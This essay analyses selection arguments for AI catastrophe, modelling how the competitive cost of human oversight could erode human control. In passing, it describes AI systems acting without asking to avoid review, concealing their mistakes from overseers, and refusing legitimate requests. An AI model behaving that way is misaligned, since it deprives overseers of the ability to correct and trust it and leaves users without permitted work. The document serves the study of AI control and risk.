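# How large a competitive penalty for human oversight the selection arguments for AI catastrophe require

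## The argument that competition removes human control, and the number it leaves out

In a selection argument for AI catastrophe, competition, rather than anyone's intention, spreads AI systems and practices that end human control. The argument doesn't require one very capable system that escapes its developers and overpowers everyone else, as many accounts of AI risk do. It starts with companies, laboratories and states that all use AI and compete with one another. Some keep people in charge, for instance by having an employee approve what the AI proposes, or by accepting a less capable AI that respects limits. Others don't. If that helps them win customers, investors or wars, AI outside human control spreads, which can happen even if every competitor would have preferred that they all keep people in charge.

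Speculation of this kind is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, trace it to the English novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Modern versions are as much about organisations as about machines, and they depend on a cost. The competitiveness penalty is the total disadvantage an actor bears for keeping its AI aligned (made to serve human interests) and under human oversight, compared with a rival that does neither. With that term in hand, the argument comes apart into five premises:

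1. Restraint carries a competitiveness penalty. Supervised, aligned AI costs more, acts more slowly or performs worse than the alternative.
2. The contest punishes a penalty of that size. A shop with slightly higher prices can keep its regular customers for decades, while a slightly slower runner loses the race.
3. The penalty lasts long enough. A shortfall that engineers remove within six months has little time to change who holds power.
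4. Nothing offsets it. Customers might pay extra for supervised AI, courts might charge careless firms for the damage they do, or a law might bind every competitor equally.
5. The world the winners make is catastrophic for humans.

The argument fails if any of these is false. All but the last concern how large something is or how long it lasts, so a reader can accept the general account and still reject the conclusion by disputing one of those sizes or durations.

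The claim about catastrophe needs a separate argument, because competition has a good record. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts non-coercive competition among the major forces behind human progress, then considers how that could reverse once governments, cultures and economies can function without people. Competition might then drive automation regardless of whether people benefit. The researcher Andrew Critch describes one possible outcome, a "production web" of automated companies that no longer need human workers or customers.

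### Hendrycks and natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, put the argument in Darwinian terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He drew on the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs in any population, living or not, that meets three conditions. These are variation (individuals differ), retention (later individuals resemble earlier ones), and differential fitness (some variants propagate more than others). Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three because AI systems differ in their goals and planning ability, developers build new ones from the designs and training data of old ones, and users adopt some far more widely than others.

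Hendrycks then tells a story about how humans lose control. At first, people check an AI's output carefully. After months or years in which nothing has needed correcting, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". Companies move from detailed instructions to open-ended goals, and give their AI systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist "will simply be outcompeted". In the executive summary, he compares them to a clothing company that insists on manual looms when its rivals have industrial ones.

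Hendrycks never estimates the competitive penalty for restraint. The loom comparison implies that it is enormous, but the passage on oversight does not depend on a large penalty. A manager who has seen no errors for a year believes that checking brings no benefit, and will cut it even if the penalty for keeping it is very small. Elsewhere he argues that an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally outperform one that never breaks it, because it has more options, but he does not estimate how often those extra options would help.

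His evidence from history has a similar gap. Chess programs of the 1990s followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning, in which a network learns its own rules from data, replaced that approach because it performed better, and developers gave up much of their ability to see why a system acts as it does. The field did trade a safety property, transparency in design, for performance. But having a person approve an AI's decisions could carry a far smaller competitive penalty than keeping its design transparent.

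Hendrycks does give numbers in one hypothetical about war. Leaders face a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they deploy them, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they hold back while the enemy does not. If they see the war as existential, they might rationally take the risk. The example works because it sets the penalty for restraint at its maximum, certain defeat. If holding back lowered the chance of victory by five percentage points, the same leaders would face a much harder choice.

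### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment*, using economics and political science. Although Butler wrote of machine supremacy, he also supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. Kulveit and colleagues make a comparable argument that economies and states have served human interests fairly well, in large part because they could not run without people. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and workers' spending sustains consumer demand. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that can fund themselves from oil instead of taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

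Cheaper machine substitutes would end that need. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have less influence because they would have less income to spend and less labour to withhold. One institution could not easily make up for the failure of another. If the state supported citizens who no longer worked, they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Decision-makers who tried to keep humans involved would "eventually be displaced by those who do not".

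Kulveit and colleagues discuss the penalty for restraint in three places. They write that companies that keep strict human oversight would probably suffer "a significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. Countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might be at a "significant disadvantage" against those that hand more power to AI. When they discuss remedies, such as mandatory oversight or limits on AI autonomy, they observe that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. That last point makes the size of the penalty decisive, but they give no figure for it in any of the three passages.

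They do ask for measurements, including AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Most of these would measure the loss of human influence after it had happened. Comparing how wealth is divided between AI-heavy and human-centred industries would come closer to measuring the competitive penalty for human oversight.

Their argument also combines two costs that may differ greatly in size. Keeping people employed across a whole company when machines could do the work more cheaply could be ruinous, while keeping a few people in charge of an otherwise automated company might cost little. The worry about lost wages and bargaining power depends only on the first cost. The claim that strict oversight makes a firm uncompetitive depends on the second being large, and evidence about the price of labour does not show that it is.

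A recent version of the argument concerns AI developers themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how these companies are delegating their own research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Once agents do most of the work, the remaining human steps are the slowest and limit the speed of the whole process, so competition pushes companies to hand those over too. According to the paper, people now review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff read about 50.

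These figures make Hendrycks's story about vanishing checks look less speculative, though people at the companies still set the overall direction and make the major decisions on training and release. The figures don't measure the competitive penalty of fuller review. The closest Pistillo and colleagues come to an estimate is Anthropic's report that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. That waiting time is hard to convert into a competitive loss because a company can run other sessions in the meantime.

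### A direction without a speed

Lewontin's conditions don't establish how large the competitive penalty for oversight is, because any difference in fitness satisfies the condition of differential fitness. A safeguard that lost a company one sale in a million would meet it, and so would one that halved the company's output. Selection would work against restraint in both cases, but in the first it might take longer than the industry lasts.

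The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis for applying Darwinism outside biology, makes the point exactly. Suppose that every actor either practises restraint or does not, and passes its practice on unchanged. Over one period, the equation then reads:

change in the restrained share = covariance of restraint and fitness ÷ average fitness

The covariance measures how much restraint and success vary together. If restraint reduces success at all, the covariance is negative and the restrained share falls. The size of the fall depends on how negative the covariance is, which the three conditions don't specify. Over time, the outcome depends on the growth gap, the difference in growth rate between unrestrained and restrained actors.

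Boudry and Friederich raise a related objection. They argue that Lewontin's criteria give only a minimal definition of natural selection, which real processes satisfy to varying degrees. One dimension on which these processes vary, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Among companies, if patents, timing and luck account for most of the difference between those that grow and those that fail, a small penalty for oversight will be hard to detect in the results.

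Hendrycks accepts much of this. He writes that the basic conditions ensure selection will occur, so the remaining question is how intense it will be. He expects high intensity if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely or face fierce economic or international competition. These are reasons to expect strong selection, but they fall short of an estimate of its strength.

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, posted on the blog Marginal Revolution in April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained about the lack of a formal model. He objected to drawing extreme conclusions from a string of verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. He wanted any model to include the fact that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He also wanted it to include people's ability to apply principal-agent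 contracts to AI, in which one party rewards another so that it has an incentive to do the job as agreed.

Cowen's first request is a little unfair to Hendrycks, who does list usefulness to the user as a source of fitness, alongside merely appearing useful. But Cowen was right that nobody could tell from the text which effect would be stronger. Both of the additions he requested concern whether something offsets the penalty, and neither would establish the penalty's size.

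Three papers from 2026 model selection among AI systems. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) let human responses affect which AI systems multiply. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, represents AI systems that design their own successors. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats alignment as an evolutionary process. Harris finds that fitness need not increase over time without further assumptions, so the idea of selection alone doesn't establish even the direction of change. Models like these can show what follows from a given competitive penalty for restraint, but finding the size of that penalty requires measurement.

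### What it would mean for selection to dominate

The required penalty is the smallest competitive disadvantage at which restrained actors lose control of outcomes within a stated time. Its value depends on which of three events "selection dominates" describes.

In the simplest case, restrained actors disappear. Companies that keep people in charge go bankrupt or sell themselves to rivals, and states that do so are conquered. The loom comparison is based on this case, which is easy to test by counting how many restrained actors remain after a given number of years. This outcome also requires a large penalty, because a firm with loyal customers or a state with secure borders can survive a disadvantage for a long time.

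Restrained actors might instead survive but with too small a share of revenue, computing power or military force. How small is too small depends on what they need it for. A group of countries with a third of the world's computing power could still bargain over the rules for AI, while a group with a thousandth of it probably could not. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, and may even grow richer, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. A falling share establishes only relative disempowerment, so anyone who calls the result catastrophic also has to explain why losing influence is itself a catastrophe or leads to one.

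Finally, restrained actors may survive by dropping the restraint. Boudry and Friederich note that companies borrow ideas from their competitors much more freely than biological lineages do, so a practice can die out while every firm that once followed it stays in business. States behave in a similar way. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion, and that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed adoption. Market shares and borders could stay the same, so an investigator would have to look inside the organisations to see who still checks the AI.

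This kind of dominance may need the smallest penalty, and it can happen fastest, since it takes a decision rather than years of lost growth. The decision also depends on the penalty leaders expect. Pistillo and colleagues quote a developer's expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself", and a company that believes this has a motive to cut human review even if the belief is false. It may not cut the review openly. Reviewers who face more AI output than they can read may approve it unread, which keeps formal approval in place without effective oversight, meaning human checking that would catch and stop a serious error.

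## Alignment tax, human-oversight cost and autonomy premium

The competitiveness penalty is the sum of several components, and writers on AI risk often use one name for more than one of them. Three of these components need separate definitions. Each is a comparison between two actors that differ in only one respect, such as two haulage companies that both use AI to plan routes, buy fuel and deal with customers.

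The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of an AI system made to serve human interests, compared with an equally advanced system that was not. Isolating it means comparing two companies that give their AI the same work and check it equally often, so that only the systems differ. If the aligned system loses a contract because it won't mislead a customer about a delivery date, that loss is part of the tax, and so is the cost of training the system to be honest.

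The human-oversight cost is the money, delay and lost quality that come from having people check or approve what an AI does. For example, two companies might run the same system on the same work, but one has a dispatcher approve every fuel purchase. That company's oversight cost includes the dispatcher's wages, the hours lorries stand idle waiting for approval, and any good purchases the dispatcher turns down.

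The autonomy premium is the gain from letting an AI plan and act on open-ended goals instead of only advising or doing set tasks. Suppose one company asks its AI for the cheapest route to Leeds, while a rival tells the same AI to cut the year's fuel bill and lets it work out how. The rival's extra gain is the autonomy premium, and the more cautious company falls behind by that amount.

The autonomy premium is the hardest of these to isolate. An AI that only advises can do nothing until a person acts on its advice, so limiting an AI to advice also adds a human check. For a fair comparison, the freer AI needs a matching check, such as a manager who approves its whole plan before it starts. Otherwise the measured gain from autonomy will include whatever the company saved by dropping the check.

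### The origin of the term "alignment tax"

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk in San Francisco by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. He spoke of a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent. He described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

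Yudkowsky described a version of the alignment tax in *Aligning adds time* (2017), which compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One builds an aligned AI, hurrying where it can while keeping its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every possible shortcut. Yudkowsky predicts that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He supports this mostly with analogies to other engineering, such as NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. These analogies make some delay plausible, but they don't establish how long it would be for AI.

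Yudkowsky's 50% is closer to an estimate of the whole competitiveness penalty, expressed as development time, than to an estimate of the alignment tax. It includes a human-oversight cost, because he lists among the sources of delay people who must approve major events and so limit how fast the system can run. Part of the delay also comes from giving up autonomy, since the careful project's AI has to keep to limited tasks while the careless project builds an "unlimited superintelligence".

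In the slides posted as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano applied the alignment tax more narrowly, only to getting an AI to try to do what people want. The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on the post that Christiano attached no tax to making the AI competent or to coping with its effects on society.

### Leike's division and his unit

Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's safety team, divided the alignment tax further in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a pretrained model, which has so far only learned from a large body of text, well enough to release it.

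Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 itself had cost to develop. Most of that effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so the development tax can shrink as a share of a growing budget. The time tax, about nine months for GPT-3, later fell to about three months because OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating that trend, since more capable models will at some point need different alignment techniques. Unlike these two taxes, a performance tax recurs every time a customer uses the model.

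Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs at inference, when it is answering rather than training, to match its unaligned counterpart. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. For example, the developer might use best-of-2, in which the model produces two answers and the developer keeps the better one. This doubles the inference computing power, so a model that always needs best-of-2 has a 100% tax.

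In another example, the model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. Leike multiplies four by 10% and arrives at a 40% tax. By Leike's own definition the answer is 30%, as a reader worked out in a comment on *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*:

computing power used = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 4) = 1.3 times the baseline

The 40% includes the one answer per task that the unaligned model would have had to produce anyway.

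Measuring the alignment tax in extra computing power puts a price on lost quality, but the measure has limits. If a model refuses every request of a certain kind, running it more times doesn't help, so the tax has no finite value. The tax also raises a company's total costs by a smaller percentage than its computing costs. A firm that spends 5% of its budget on inference would see total costs rise by only 5% under a 100% tax. Leike gives a similar calculation for AI systems that do alignment research. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises that only to 11%. Leike's remark that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive therefore fits companies that sell access to a model better than it fits their customers, because computing makes up much of the price of access.

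### Money, performance and time

Leike distinguishes kinds of loss to the developer, whereas Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes ways a system can compete. A system is cost-competitive if it is cheap to build or run compared with its rivals, performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, and date-competitive if its developers can have it ready as soon as its rivals are, or not much later.

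In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a single laboratory's AI improves so abruptly that the first project to succeed wins control of the future. A project that takes 100 days longer loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In a second scenario, billions of AI agents come to dominate the world economy over several decades, and a 100-day delay hardly matters because price and quality decide the outcome. In a third, powerful factions struggle for nearly a decade, and the quality of an AI adviser matters much more than its price.

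The alignment tax, the human-oversight cost and the forgone autonomy premium can each take any of these forms:

| | Money | Performance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment tax | Staff and computing power for alignment training | Weaker results, or refusals of legitimate requests | Months between pretraining and release |
| Human-oversight cost | Reviewers' wages | Good actions that reviewers reject | Waiting for approval |
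| Autonomy premium forgone | Staff who plan the work and carry out the advice | Opportunities nobody thought to ask the AI about | Pauses between one set task and the next |

A safeguard that is a tolerable handicap in one contest can therefore be a crippling one in another. Kokotajlo's example is impact regularization, designing an AI to avoid having large effects on the world. Kokotajlo suspects that such an AI would perform well enough in the gradual economic scenario but badly as an adviser to leaders in the struggle between factions, because advice there is useless unless it has large effects.

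### Cases that separate the costs

If no one checks a fully aligned AI, its owner's only competitive penalty is the alignment tax, since the AI acts freely and needs no reviewers. If the tax is small, the owner can compete with almost anyone. A selection argument could therefore be right that competition removes human oversight but wrong that this results in catastrophe. However, the owner has difficulty knowing that the AI is aligned, and any testing that establishes this before release is part of the alignment tax.

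An unaligned AI that people check at every step carries no alignment tax and the highest human-oversight cost. These checks may still be ineffective. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure. The AI may also avoid the checks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI that chooses between acting and asking, while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. Review happens only if the AI asks and the human oversees, and the human cannot override an AI that acts without asking. Safety in this model depends on corrigibility, a willingness to accept human correction, which an unaligned AI may lack. A company using such an AI needs a barrier that the AI can't skip, such as a bank rule that rejects any payment without a human signature, and this adds to the oversight cost.

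An aligned AI confined to advice incurs the alignment tax and forgoes the autonomy premium. Adding the wages of the person who acts on the advice as an oversight cost would count the same labour twice, because the forgone premium already includes it. For example, a doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion and then treats the patient is doing work that a freer AI might have done. Only the time the doctor spends checking the AI's opinion is oversight.

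The fourth and final cost is that of supporting humans. Suppose a firm keeps 500 clerks on the payroll after an AI has taken over their work, and none of them checks what the AI does. The firm pays their wages whether or not the AI is aligned, and even if the AI has complete freedom to act, so it could have a crippling wage bill without bearing any of the costs defined so far. A country bears the same cost when it taxes automated companies to pay for pensions, or keeps land for housing when it could hold data centres.

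The cost of supporting humans grows with the number of people and how well they live, whereas the oversight cost grows with the number of actions that people review. People often mistake the support cost for one of the others because it also puts humans at a disadvantage against machines. It would remain even if alignment were free and nobody checked anything, because an AI that serves people has to leave them something to live on. An owner who spends the profits on a comfortable life can run as efficient a business as a rival who reinvests everything, but the business will grow more slowly.

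Kokotajlo discusses a related fear that, in an extremely competitive AI economy, efficient self-replicating systems will crowd out art, philosophy and leisure. If so, aligned AI might lose to unaligned AI for the same reason, because unaligned AI will sacrifice things humans value for any advantage. Kokotajlo replies that the gains from such sacrifices may be small, and small gains would decide only extremely intense contests over cost and performance.

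### When the costs add and when they trade off

The losses in output from alignment, human checking and restricted autonomy affect one another in practice, but combining them would be simple if they were independent. Suppose alignment lowers a company's output by 5%, human checking takes 10% of what remains, and confining the AI to set tasks takes 20% of what remains after that. If these losses are independent, the company keeps 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68.4%, of its rival's output. The penalty is 31.6%, slightly below the 35% that adding the percentages would give.

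The link between alignment and oversight runs through the number of decisions that reach a person. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cost of handling one case, such as an insurance claim:

cost per case = (cost of an AI decision × all decisions) + (extra cost of a human decision × decisions passed to a human)

The last term is the human-oversight cost in money. Suppose a case involves 50 decisions, and AI makes 45 of them at two cents each while a person makes the other five at $4 each. The case costs $20.90, which is $19.90 more than if AI made every decision. If only one decision goes to a person, the total falls to $4.98. Anything that lets a company safely pass fewer decisions to people, including better alignment, can therefore save much more than cheaper AI would. It also frees reviewers' time for the work that most needs checking. *Minimal Oversight* (2026)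 observes that a code reviewer who keeps re-checking a reliable module has less time for a fragile one.

A model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how much checking a given level of risk justifies. Let *a* be the share of an AI's actions that no one reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one. Errors can also spread from one unreviewed action to another, at a rate β. The expected cost per action is then

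(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + β*a*)

and, when *h* is below *c*, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is

*a*\* = (*c* − *h*) ÷ 2β*h*

or 1 if the formula gives a larger number. With β at 1.5 and expected harm at 80% of the cost of a review, the company should leave 8% of actions unreviewed and check the other 92%. With expected harm at 30% of that cost, it should leave 78% unreviewed and check only 22%. (The source describes this lower ratio as a third, but an exact third would give 67%.) When harm exceeds the cost of a review, it should check everything.

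Between the 80% case and the 30% case, the lowest achievable cost per action falls from 0.99 to 0.73 of the cost of one review. If better alignment caused the whole improvement, the company could pay an alignment tax on every action of up to about 26% of the cost of a review and still save money. An estimate that added this tax to the cost of checking before the improvement would overstate the penalty.

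A company that sets its level of review by the harm it expects to pay for may remove checks that ought to stay. It may review very little if the damage falls on outsiders. It also counts only the harm it knows about, so an AI that conceals its mistakes lowers the company's estimate just as an AI that makes none would. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand over a task and how carefully to check the result. In the model, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can switch the worker abruptly from checking to not checking.

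A company that doubts its AI will review more of the AI's work and hesitate to give it open-ended goals, so it pays more for oversight and forgoes more of the autonomy premium. The two can rise together only so far, because an AI that does less gives people less to review. Adding the cost of checking a fully autonomous agent at every step to the premium lost by confining it to advice would overstate the penalty, because no company does both.

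Companies also have options between approving every step and approving none. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. An AI could act alone within set bounds, ask when it reaches their edge, and stop or escalate to a person when a task would take it beyond them. More serious actions would require more confidence that they fall within the bounds. This could preserve much of the autonomy premium at a modest oversight cost if people can write suitable bounds and the AI respects them. Alignment helps with the second condition. In the comment on Christiano's slides, Shah hoped that an AI with the right motivation would check with people before taking unusual, irreversible actions.

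### Evidence about one cost, conclusions about another

A selection argument equivocates when it supports a claim about one of these costs with evidence about another. Hendrycks's story of how humans lose control involves all four within a few paragraphs. Cheap machine labour relates to the cost of supporting humans, dropping checks relates to the oversight cost, and weakening rules against lawbreaking relates to the alignment tax. The story illustrates the autonomy premium with a company that has its AI write advertisements from detailed descriptions, then finds it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign. Hendrycks then draws a single conclusion about companies that resist.

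But a company can accept some of these changes and refuse others. The advertiser could let its AI design the entire campaign and have one person approve it before publication, keeping most of the autonomy premium for the cost of a single review. The efficiency of open-ended goals is no evidence that the advertiser would lose to a rival that skipped the review.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) groups two drawbacks of oversight together, saying that it can be expensive and that it can undermine the main attraction of AI agents, their ability to operate autonomously. The first is a human-oversight cost and the second is a forgone autonomy premium. But the paper describes meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, and an agent supervised this way still acts on its own until someone intervenes. The paper also raises the problem that agents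 can work too fast for people to follow, and supervision reduces an agent's autonomy mainly when people have to slow it down to watch it.

Sceptics can make the same mistake by inferring from a negative alignment tax that restraint carries no penalty and that selection arguments therefore fail at their first premise. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, so for most uses the alignment tax was negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the significant tax researchers long predicted looks increasingly unlikely. But customers' preference for aligned models doesn't show that a company that reviews its AI's work can keep up with one that doesn't. Alignment could even increase the autonomy premium, because the more reliably an AI pursues an open-ended goal, the more a company gives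 up by confining it to set tasks.

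## How a cost becomes a loss of share

A company that pays for oversight has less money to invest, so it grows a little more slowly than rivals that skip the expense. Its market share shrinks year after year and rarely vanishes all at once.

Let *R* be the combined output of all restrained actors and *U* the combined output of all unrestrained ones. Suppose *R* grows at a steady rate *g* and *U* at the higher rate *g* + *s*, so that *s* is the growth gap. After *t* years, with R₀ and U₀ as the starting outputs and *e* (about 2.718) as the base of natural logarithms:

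R = R₀ × e^(gt)

U = U₀ × e^((g + s)t)

Dividing the first line by the second gives

R ÷ U = (R₀ ÷ U₀) × e^(−st)

Growth common to both groups cancels out, so a boom or slump that affects everyone equally doesn't change their shares. R ÷ U expresses the restrained share as odds, so a share of 50% means odds of 1, and a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. With a growth gap of 0.1, or ten percentage points a year, restrained actors that start with half the market have 27% of it after ten years and 12% after twenty.

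The same result in terms of the restrained share *x* is the replicator equation for two types, a continuous-time relative of the Price equation:

rate of change of x = −s × x × (1 − x)

At a gap of 0.1, the restrained group loses 2.5 percentage points a year when it has half the market, but only 0.1 points when it has 1%. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives this equation for the capital behind two kinds of trading behaviour. The derivation requires only that capital and imitators move towards whatever has performed well, not that any trader chooses the best strategy.

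A share takes 4.6 ÷ *s* years to fall from 50% to 1%, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 99. Different starting and ending shares change only the 4.6.

| Growth gap per year | Years from 50% to 10% | Years from 50% to 1% | Years from 50% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 220 | 460 | 691 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 92 | 138 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 46 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

The gap has to be the difference between growth rates, not their ratio. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticised biologists for using the ratio, which doesn't determine how fast one type replaces another. "Our rivals grow 10% faster" could mean 2.2% a year against 2%, or 55% against 50%. The fall to a 1% share takes about 2,300 years in the first case and 92 years in the second.

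*The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) reproduces a list of 17 cases in which a new product or process displaced an old one. Going from 10% to 90% of the market took the newcomer between just over eight years (detergent replacing soap in Japan) and 58 years (synthetic rubber and synthetic fibres). These times correspond to growth gaps of about 0.5 and 0.08 per year. The list includes only successful newcomers, so it leaves out advantages too weak to displace anything and is poor evidence of how large a typical gap is.

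Real growth gaps also vary from year to year. The economist Stan Metcalfe writes in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that shares follow a smooth S-shaped curve over time only when there are two types with constant growth rates. In general, shares depend on the accumulated gap, which is the sum of the yearly gaps so far. A gap of 0.2 that lasts five years has the same effect as a gap of 0.02 that lasts fifty. Restrained actors that start with half the market fall to 1% when the accumulated gap reaches 4.6.

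### From running costs to growth

Peterka's part of the 1978 report supplies the link between costs and growth. It assumes that an established producer pays for expansion out of its own profits. The growth rate is then the profit on each unit of output divided by the capital needed to produce one more unit. If two producers sell at the same price and need the same capital, the price cancels when one growth rate is subtracted from the other:

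growth gap = extra cost per unit of output ÷ capital per unit of output

A company with yearly output worth 100 and running costs of 80 has a surplus of 20 to reinvest. If it spends 5 on oversight, the surplus falls to 15, so a cost equal to 5% of output removes a quarter of its growth. The effect on its share depends on how much capital the business needs.

| | Capital-heavy business | Capital-light business |
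|---|---|---|
| Capital behind an output of 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Yearly growth without oversight | 20% | 100% |
| Yearly growth with oversight | 15% | 75% |
| Years from 50% to 1% | 108 | 34 |

The last row assumes that companies reinvest once a year. In the capital-heavy business, this multiplies the odds by 1.15 ÷ 1.20 each year, which is equivalent to a continuous gap of 0.043. If companies reinvested continuously, the gap there would be the full 0.05 and the fall would take 92 years, compared with 18 years in the capital-light business.

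Thin margins make the same expense more damaging in some businesses. Suppose running costs are 94 instead of 80, but the company still grows at 20% because it needs only 30 of capital. Oversight costing 5 now takes five sixths of the surplus of 6, so growth drops to 3.3% and the company's share falls to 1% in about 31 years. If the same company needed 100 of capital, oversight would cut its growth from 6% to 1%, and the fall in share would take 95 years, not much less than for the more profitable company. Thin margins and fast growth therefore lower the required penalty most when they occur together, which is possible only if each unit of output needs little capital.

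Customers may pay more for a better product, as households did for oil heating when coal was cheaper, and Peterka's model subtracts that premium from the product's cost. If customers would pay an extra 3 for supervised AI, an oversight cost of 5 counts as 2. Outside investors can also add to the money a company has available for growth. Peterka treats outside money as essential for starting a new technology but assumes that an established one funds its own growth. If investors keep funding expansion, the growth gap depends on which companies they back as well as on current profits.

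### One-off and recurring penalties

Suppose restrained and unrestrained actors each produce 50 units, and the restrained ones lose 10% of their output once, perhaps while they solve a safety problem. They now produce 45 of 95 units, or 47.4%. If both groups then grow at the same rate, that share stays at 47.4%. The same 10% loss every year would reduce their share to 1% in about 44 years.

The single loss adds 0.105 to the accumulated gap, about 2% of the 4.6 needed. A one-off penalty would have to destroy almost 99% of the restrained group's output to produce the whole gap. A delay also causes a one-off loss, but the size of that loss depends on how fast everyone else is growing. If output doubles every year, missing one month of growth reduces a 50% share to 48.6%. If output doubles every month, the same delay reduces the share to 33.3%.

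This result depends on exponential growth, in which an economy's growth rate doesn't change with its size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI made growth superexponential, with the growth rate rising as output rises. An economy could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. In the paper's simplest model, each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output, so the larger country grows faster and its lead widens without any further penalty.

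This kind of growth greatly enlarges the effect of a one-off loss. If the unrestrained group starts at 50 and the restrained group at 45, and the larger group initially grows at 20% a year, then after four years the larger group has grown fivefold and the restrained share has fallen from 47.4% to 39%. Less than a year later, the larger group is fifty times its original size and the restrained share is 13%. Such growth can't continue forever, and Forethought describes forces that would weaken its effect on shares. Countries that trade with each other grow partly as a unit, and countries that are behind can copy technology that the leader had to discover. Forethought finds the objection about copying fairly convincing and thinks a leading country would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent it.

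### Where the formula fails

Luck can swamp a small growth gap. Population geneticists call the equivalent effect genetic drift, the random change in a population's make-up that occurs because chance affects which individuals leave descendants. Casillas and Barbadilla (2017), in *Molecular Population Genetics*, give the dividing line as

|Nₑ × s| = 1

where *s* is here the advantage or disadvantage per generation. Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same genetic diversity as the real one. Below 1, chance dominates, and above it selection does. In a population of 50, chance outweighs any disadvantage much smaller than 2% per generation. In a population of a million, selection can act on one of 0.001%.

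A similar calculation applies to companies. Suppose luck makes the yearly growth difference between a restrained company and its rival vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If each year's luck is independent, its total effect typically grows with the square root of time, as Lo and Zhao also find for competing AI lineages, while the effect of a steady growth gap grows in proportion to time. A gap of 10 percentage points a year then takes nine years to match the typical effect of luck, and a gap of 1 point takes 900. With a hundred equal-sized companies on each side, much of the luck averages out and the 1-point gap takes only nine years. A small penalty for oversight is therefore more likely to decide the outcome among thousands of software firms than among five AI laboratories.

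Drift can still eliminate restraint. A variant with no advantage or disadvantage has a chance of taking over the whole population equal to its starting share. If restraint began with a tenth of a small industry and carried a negligible penalty, it would have about a 90% chance of disappearing.

Imitation can spread an unrestrained practice much faster than differences in growth can. If firms using the practice grow 20% a year and the others grow 15%, the practice takes 108 years to go from 1% of the market to half through growth alone. Mansfield found that half the firms in an industry had begun using an important innovation within five to ten years on average, as Metcalfe reports. Profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in how quickly different innovations spread, so a larger penalty would still speed up the loss of restraint. Switching over completely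 took longer. Of 30 railroads that Mansfield studied, more than 70% needed over eight years to convert fully to diesel. Dropping a human check could go faster, since it doesn't require buying new equipment.

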